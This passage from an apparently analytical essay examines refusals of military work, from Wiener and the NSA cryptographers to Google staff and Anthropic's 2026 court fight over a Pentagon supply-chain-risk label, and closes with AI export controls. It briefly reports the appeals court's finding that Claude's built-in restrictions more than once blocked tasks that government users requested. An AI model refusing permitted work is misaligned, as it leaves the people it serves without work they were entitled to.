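| Law | A 2010 provision on military purchasing | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a supply chain risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
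| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Advance notice | The Pentagon had to give it | Any failure to give it did no harm |
| Outcome | Judge set the designation aside | Judges upheld it, two to one |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin considered whether Anthropic was able to commit sabotage. Undisputed evidence showed that the company could not see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Any new version was a separate model, which the Pentagon tested before using. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had become hostile in the press. Lin held that the Pentagon could buy its AI from any company it chose, but that the Constitution does not allow the government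 to punish a company for its opinions.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, defended the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He agreed with Lin that officials cannot end a court's review merely by mentioning national security, but he thought she had given too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

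The appeals court in Washington took a view closer to his. In April it had refused to suspend the designation because it did not want to manage the military's purchase of AI during a war. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In September she joined Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that Anthropic manipulates Claude every time it trains a new version. Katsas wrote that it did not matter that the company could not reach old versions, since the military could not use AI "trapped in amber". He also considered the company's good intentions irrelevant, because the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

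The majority also had some evidence that built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the judges' observation that this had happened more than once. Lin had examined one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

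Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists manipulation alongside sabotage and malicious functions, and she concluded that it covers only deceptive, hostile acts, not a supplier openly enforcing its contract. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had filed a brief on Anthropic's side, made a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

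The majority's reading has no obvious limit, since every AI company shapes its models by training them. It would let a secretary exclude any AI company on the ground that its next model might refuse something. The majority accepted Lin's conclusions about the narrower 2010 law, so the two courts do not strictly conflict on the definition of a risk.

They do conflict on the motive. The appeals court's view has support in the record, because Hegseth had ordered the same "any lawful use" clause into all the department's AI contracts in January, before the quarrel became heated. But a dispute over one clause does not explain why he barred contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, or why he accused it of "arrogance and betrayal" in his announcement. The simplest explanation is that the refusal started the dispute, and anger at the company's public criticism made the penalty much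 harsher.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

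According to Anthropic's own evidence, the designation threatened it with the cancellation of contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Its refusal has not kept AI from the uses it objected to, since the Pentagon now has agreements with eight other companies. Michael described these agreements as declarations of support for "all lawful use cases". However, the lawsuits made public the negotiators' e-mails, the ultimatum and the four-page memorandum behind the designation. These documents would probably have stayed private if Anthropic had quietly given way.

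### Researchers outside the companies

Academics have less to do with such contracts, but Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia think academics share responsibility for them. They borrow the term "implicated subject" from the scholar Michael Rothberg, who applies it to people who contribute to or benefit from a harmful system without controlling it. They argue that AI researchers fit this description because the military has funded the field since the 1960s and companies turn open research into military products. They cite an estimate that the potential value of the Pentagon's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion between 2022 and 2023. Even calls for proposals in basic research sometimes ask universities to train students "for the defense workforce".

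They advise researchers to refuse military money where they can, and otherwise to examine what their work contributes and look for collective ways to sabotage military aims. They recognise that a student on a visa risks far more than a tenured professor. Their case rests on the belief that killing is always a profound harm, so it will not persuade someone who thinks Ukraine is right to use AI against Russian drones. It also leaves a problem that Wiener recognised in his own case, which is that a researcher who turns down a military grant but publishes the same result has hardly kept it from the military.

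Some employees have turned to governments instead. In an open letter of 28 July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,100 people at AI companies asked the United States to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Their concern was how fast AI might advance once it does much of the research itself, not weapons, and signing did not commit them to stop working. Governments could slow all the companies at once, which Google's staff and Anthropic could not do. But the administration they were asking for help was then fighting Anthropic in court over two limits on the use of AI.

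## Why some refusals worked and others did not

Few of the refusals since 1946 stopped the work that the refusers objected to, though several made an organisation change course. The fourth column of the table shows whether someone else could probably have supplied what the refusers withheld soon enough for the organisation to carry on.

| Case | What they refused to do | How many | Could the organisation replace them? | Was the work secret? | Allies | Result |
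|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener, 1947 | Send a missile engineer a paper | 1 | Yes, the government had the paper | Partly | None | Missile work continued |
| Grothendieck, 1970 | Stay at an institute with military money | 1 | Hardly, but it could do without him | No | Few colleagues | The institute kept the money |
| Cryptographers, 1977 to 1981 | Keep quiet about their results | A few dozen | Others had similar ideas | The NSA's evidence was | Universities, newspapers | They published |
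| AMS vote, 1988 | Support Star Wars | 4,034 voters | Yes | Partly | Some AMS officers | The AMS stayed out and the programme continued |
| Export rules, 1991 to 2000 | Accept licences for publishing code | A handful in court or under investigation | The state wanted silence, not labour | No | Software companies, Congress | The government dropped most of the rules |
| Elsevier, 2012 | Write, referee or edit for the publisher | Nearly 16,000 | Yes, one at a time | No | Scientists in other fields | Elsevier dropped a bill but kept its bundles |
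| NSA critics, since 2013 | Work for the agency or take its grants | 70 at one conference | Yes | Yes | Civil liberties groups | Recruiting continued |
| ISO experts, 2017 | Approve two NSA techniques | Experts from several countries | No, the NSA needed their approval | Partly | One another | The NSA dropped all but the strongest versions |
| KAIST, 2018 | Visit, host or collaborate | More than 50 | Not easily | Partly | Colleagues in some 30 countries | A promise within five days |
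| Project Maven, 2018 | Analyse drone footage | About 4,000 signed, at least 12 left | Google could not quickly, but the Pentagon could replace Google | At first | Newspapers | Google left and Palantir took over |
| Police work, 2020 | Help police departments | More than 1,400 | Yes | Partly | Local campaigners | No known effect on any department |
| Philadelphia congress, 2026 | Attend | More than 2,600 | Mostly | No | French and Brazilian societies, in part | The congress stayed |
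| Google staff, 2026 | Do classified military work | About 1,000 signed, 2 left | More easily than in 2018 | Yes | Few | Google signed |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Allow two military uses of Claude | 1 company | Yes, with eight others | Yes | Rivals' staff, a trade association | It lost the business, but documents became public |
| Association for Human Mathematics, 2026 | Help AI companies | About 1,000 | Mostly | The models were | Other critics of the companies | No clear effect |

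### Patterns and exceptions

The outcomes depended more on what people could withhold than on how many refused. About fifty researchers got a promise from KAIST in five days, while more than 2,600 mathematicians could not get a congress moved. KAIST wanted to work with the leading AI researchers, several of whom had signed the letter. The NSA could not get its techniques into an ISO standard without the experts' approval.

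Grothendieck is an exception. He was harder to replace than anyone else in the table, but his resignation alone did not sway the board. Being eminent gives a refuser leverage only if the decision-makers think they need that person.

Organisations also gave way when doing so meant giving up little. KAIST renounced weapons it said it had never meant to build, Elsevier withdrew its support for a bill, and Google gave up a contract worth a few million dollars. On this basis, the Pentagon should have given way to Anthropic, since it had accepted the company's two conditions in July 2025. But officials feared that suppliers would go on to set more conditions, so they believed they would be giving up much more than two uses of one product.

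Powerful allies helped most in the campaign against the export rules. Software companies wanted the same thing as the cryptographers, and more than half the House of Representatives backed a bill to make that change. Anthropic also had allies and won one of its two lawsuits, but this could not make the Pentagon buy Claude on Anthropic's terms.

Secrecy usually protects the organisation. According to Nolan, a Google DeepMind researcher said that many staff had not heard of the 2026 Pentagon deal because Google never clearly told them that it was negotiating or had signed. But Project Maven was also confidential, and employees found out in time to oppose it. The Philadelphia congress was not secret, yet the boycott failed.

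The sharpest difference is between refusing to work and refusing to keep quiet. An agency can get a job done despite refusals if enough other people accept it, but it cannot suppress a result if even one person who knows it publishes it. This gave Hellman and Zimmermann an advantage over Google's staff. However, publishing a warning does not change a standard, as Shumow and Ferguson found with the NSA's random number generator.

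### "If I refuse, someone else will do it"

Even where an organisation gave way, the work often continued elsewhere, as Maven did at Palantir. This is the strongest practical argument against refusing to work, and Norbert Wiener came to accept it when he decided that others would soon reach his results on computing. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the argument in a 1975 essay, later published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). He imagined a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that otherwise someone else will do it.

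Glover pointed out that a hired killer or a concentration camp guard could also say that someone else would do the job anyway. Most people reject the excuse in those cases, yet it is hard to answer for anyone who judges actions by their consequences. Asking "What if everyone did that?" does not help. Glover drew on the philosopher David Lyons's argument that the question has to include all the relevant facts. It then becomes "What if every qualified scientist accepted such a job when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it?" The weapons would get made either way, so the consequences still give no reason to refuse.

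Glover found a better reply in the side effects of accepting the job:

- The scientist could do something useful instead, and the person who would otherwise have taken the job is less likely to choose work for its social value.
- Someone who refuses on principle makes such work a little less respectable among colleagues, and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite.
- A scientist who takes the job intending to work slowly has to deceive people every day, and may find it hard to keep that habit out of the rest of life.

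The last point also counts against Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia's advice that researchers who cannot avoid military money should look for ways to sabotage military aims. They recommend doing this collectively, which would at least let researchers avoid deceiving close colleagues.

Glover accepted that these effects do not always outweigh the reasons for taking the job. An unknown scientist with a large family and no other offers loses a great deal by refusing and influences few colleagues. Most people who turn down the NSA are much more like that scientist than like Grothendieck.

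Sometimes each person's action does too little harm for anyone to notice. In Glover's example, 100 armed bandits each steal a villager's lunch of 100 beans. A week later they return, and each takes one bean from every villager. Nobody can feel the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed no one, though the villagers are as hungry as they were the first time. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. His reasoning applies to a gradual harm such as mass surveillance, to which thousands of people contribute a little. It does not apply to an election or a job that needs a fixed number of workers, where one more vote or worker may change nothing.

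Some people refuse whatever the consequences. Glover called this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's declaration that lies may come into the world, but not through him. Bernard Williams had defended a similar idea with a story in which a traveller finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives, and the soldiers offer to free nineteen if the traveller shoots one. Williams thought the traveller should perhaps accept, but that a theory which treats this as obvious ignores people's special responsibility for what they do themselves.

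Glover replied that refusing in such a case keeps one person's hands clean while other people bear the harm. He also warned against confusing admiring a person's character with agreeing that they acted rightly. But he acknowledged that Solzhenitsyn's defiance had done incalculable good in Russia, which suggests that calculating consequences can easily leave out the most important ones.

Derek Parfit developed Glover's example in Reasons and Persons (1984). He argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no noticeable difference by itself. This is a good answer to a scientist who claims to have done nothing wrong, but it does not show that refusing would prevent anything, as most people who refuse publicly hope it will.

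### How many people it takes

Whether refusal can stop a job depends on how many other qualified people are willing to do it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 700 qualified people apply for 35 posts at an agency and 35 of them refuse on principle. The agency still has 665 candidates and fills every post. If the refusers are a random selection, on average fewer than two of them would have been among the best 35 (35 × 35 ÷ 700 = 1.75). The agency loses only the difference in quality between them and the next candidates on its list. To leave a single post empty, 666 people would have to refuse.

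If only 12 people in the world can do a job that needs 10, 3 refusals are enough to stop the work until someone trains replacements. The Google researcher Alex Turner reasoned similarly when he concentrated on winning over Jeff Dean.

But in the second case, one person's refusal changes whether the job gets done only if exactly 2 of the other 11 also refuse. If each of them independently has a 1 per cent chance of refusing, this happens about 0.5 per cent of the time. If the chance is 20 per cent, it happens about 30 per cent of the time. If the chance is 50 per cent, it happens only about 3 per cent of the time, because the others have almost certainly stopped the job already. People therefore have the most reason to refuse when they expect some of the others to refuse, but not so many that the job would stop without them.

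Support also makes refusal safer, since an employer can dismiss one objector more easily than a whole team. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that a small change in one person's willingness to act can greatly change how many people join in. Suppose one of ten employees will refuse alone, another will refuse once one person has, another once two have, and so on. All ten end up refusing. If the employee who was waiting for one person waits for two instead, only the first refuses. The two groups have almost identical views, so the difference between 4,000 signatures at Google in 2018 and about 1,000 in 2026 does not prove that employees' views changed by that much.

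This is why it matters whether people can see what their colleagues think. Closing Google's internal mailing lists made that harder, and so did the anonymity of a third of the first signers in 2026, though it protected them. Organisers could ask people to sign a pledge that takes effect only when a stated number have joined, so that nobody risks refusing alone. None of the boycotts of Elsevier, the police or the Philadelphia congress had such a threshold.

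### Leaving and objecting from inside

People who object to what their employer does also have to decide whether to leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and complaining from inside "voice". He argued that managers take complaints more seriously when the people complaining could leave. But if leaving is too easy, those who care most go first, and the organisation loses the people most likely to criticise it.

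Google's employees combined the two in 2018. In 2026, the two known resignations each removed a senior critic from the company. Wiener's departure from computing may also have removed a senior critic from that field.

People who stay in an organisation to object also risk being ignored. Hirschman used the example of American officials who doubted the Vietnam War to show how an organisation can make someone its official dissenter, whose colleagues expect the objections and discount them. The seven members of Turner's proposed panel for reviewing military contracts could have become such dissenters, although managers would have had to tell employees when they overruled the panel.

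Hirschman placed the boycott between exit and voice, because boycotters leave but promise to return if the organisation changes. The promise is useful only if the organisation knows what would bring them back. KAIST knew, but Keith Devlin's condition for the NSA was much vaguer, and the Just Mathematics Collective set none for the police.

### How AI differs from cryptography

Cryptographers who fell out with the NSA could continue their research at universities. Research on the strongest AI models needs computing power that a few companies own, so people who leave those companies often cannot continue the same work. This weakens refusal, because researchers who refuse have more to lose. Academic conferences offer only a partial alternative, since large technology companies contribute about a quarter of the papers there, according to Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia.

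The small number of companies could also have made refusal more effective. If they had all insisted on Anthropic's two conditions, the Pentagon would have had no American supplier of comparable models. But the companies were competing for the same contracts, and Anthropic's rivals signed.

High pay makes it easier for individuals to refuse, because an engineer with savings can afford to resign and a new graduate with debts often cannot. But it also gives them more to lose and attracts people to replace them. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that technology workers had never organised particularly well because their employers had usually treated them very well. Unions seemed unnecessary to them until the layoffs began.

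AI company staff also know things that outsiders do not, and they can reveal them more easily than NSA mathematicians, who face prepublication review. This makes refusal more effective, since Google's employees could oppose Maven only because they had found out about it. The advantage shrinks as the work moves onto classified networks, where even the company cannot see what its customer does.

Unlike the NSA, AI companies have customers who can go elsewhere, as in the boycott over OpenAI's Pentagon deal. This is probably the clearest advantage AI researchers have, but it depends on public attention. According to Nolan, Google's later deal drew less attention than OpenAI's.

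The automation of AI research weakens refusal most, and the effect will probably grow. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan said that automation was already reducing staff numbers and making protests like the one in 2018 harder to organize. Suppose AI cuts the number of people needed in the example above from 10 to 4. Then 9 of the 12 qualified people would have to refuse, instead of 3. The few who still direct the research may become harder to replace individually, but they are likely to be the people closest to management.

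### What export rules leave to researchers

Governments have treated published work leniently in both encryption and AI. Since 2000 Americans have been able to post publicly available encryption source code without a licence if they notify the government. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule restricting transfers of the weights, or learned numbers, of the most advanced AI models. The rule did not apply to open-source models, according to Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China* (2025). It also left out closed models trained with fewer than 10^26 computing operations, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. A fixed limit like this can go out of date, as the 40-bit limit on encryption keys did.

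The government never enforced the rule, and the Commerce Department formally cancelled it in November 2026 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The new rule restricts chip exports to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries.

Companies that keep their models closed are more exposed. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreigners, including its own employees. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes extending export controls to AI models and access to them as unprecedented. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) describes the legal authority as plausible but the facts as murky. The government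 lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). A foreign researcher at an American company therefore has to worry about the government's permission as well as the employer's.

By contrast, the administration reportedly left American companies' open-weight models, which anyone can download, out of its voluntary safety review of new frontier models (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*).

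China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026. The official notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), adds 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list, but exempts technology that has already become public through open-source release, academic papers or similar routes. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, reported how a commerce ministry spokesperson explained the draft:

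| Activity | Treatment under the Chinese draft |
|---|---|
| Using AI to generate and mutate malicious code | On the list of banned exports |
| Using AI to help find software vulnerabilities | On the list of exports that need a licence |
| New open-source release of AI technology on the list | Automatic licence, almost as soon as the exporter applies |
| Installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad | Needs a licence |
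| Access through websites, apps or programming interfaces | Not covered |

The exemption covers what is already public, so it does not by itself free someone to publish a listed technology for the first time. American cryptographers had the same problem in the 1970s. An automatic licence is not much more burdensome than the American notice for source code, but officials can later stop granting licences automatically. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that Chinese authorities had discussed restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

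Public comment on the draft closed on 15 November, and exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since October. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two Chinese AI companies, had registered to release models openly and license them abroad.

The American exemption for published code helped cryptographers because they wanted to publish. It is much less useful to AI researchers who object to military uses, because they want to control who uses a model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose that control once they publish the weights. Anyone, including an army, can then download the model.

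AI researchers may also have weaker legal protection. The judges who sided with Daniel Bernstein reasoned that cryptographers write source code to explain ideas to one another. Nobody writes a model's weights by hand, and hardly anyone can read ideas in them. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections.

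### How far the comparison can be trusted

The table has only fifteen cases. Five yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the work was secret or the demand was easy to meet, can combine in 32 ways, so many explanations would fit the same results. The cases are also not independent. Google made protest harder after it gave way over Maven, and in 2026 some Pentagon officials hesitated to deal with the company because they remembered that episode. A successful refusal can therefore make the next one harder or make a customer more cautious, and fifteen cases are too few to tell which effect is stronger.

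The most useful evidence about refusals is secret. AI companies do not report how many engineers ask to leave a military project, just as the NSA does not report declined offers. If managers dropped a plan because they expected staff to object, outsiders would probably never hear of it, and refusal would look less effective than it is.

None of the cases has a proper comparison group. The best test would compare similar companies or university departments, some with organised refusals and some without, before and after the same contract came up. The closest available comparison is between Google in 2018 and Google in 2026, but by 2026 the company had new rivals, a different product and a much larger military market.

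The table also has no cases from China or Russia, where researchers who refuse military work risk much more by saying so publicly. The patterns come from places where newspapers could report refusals and people who refused usually stayed free.
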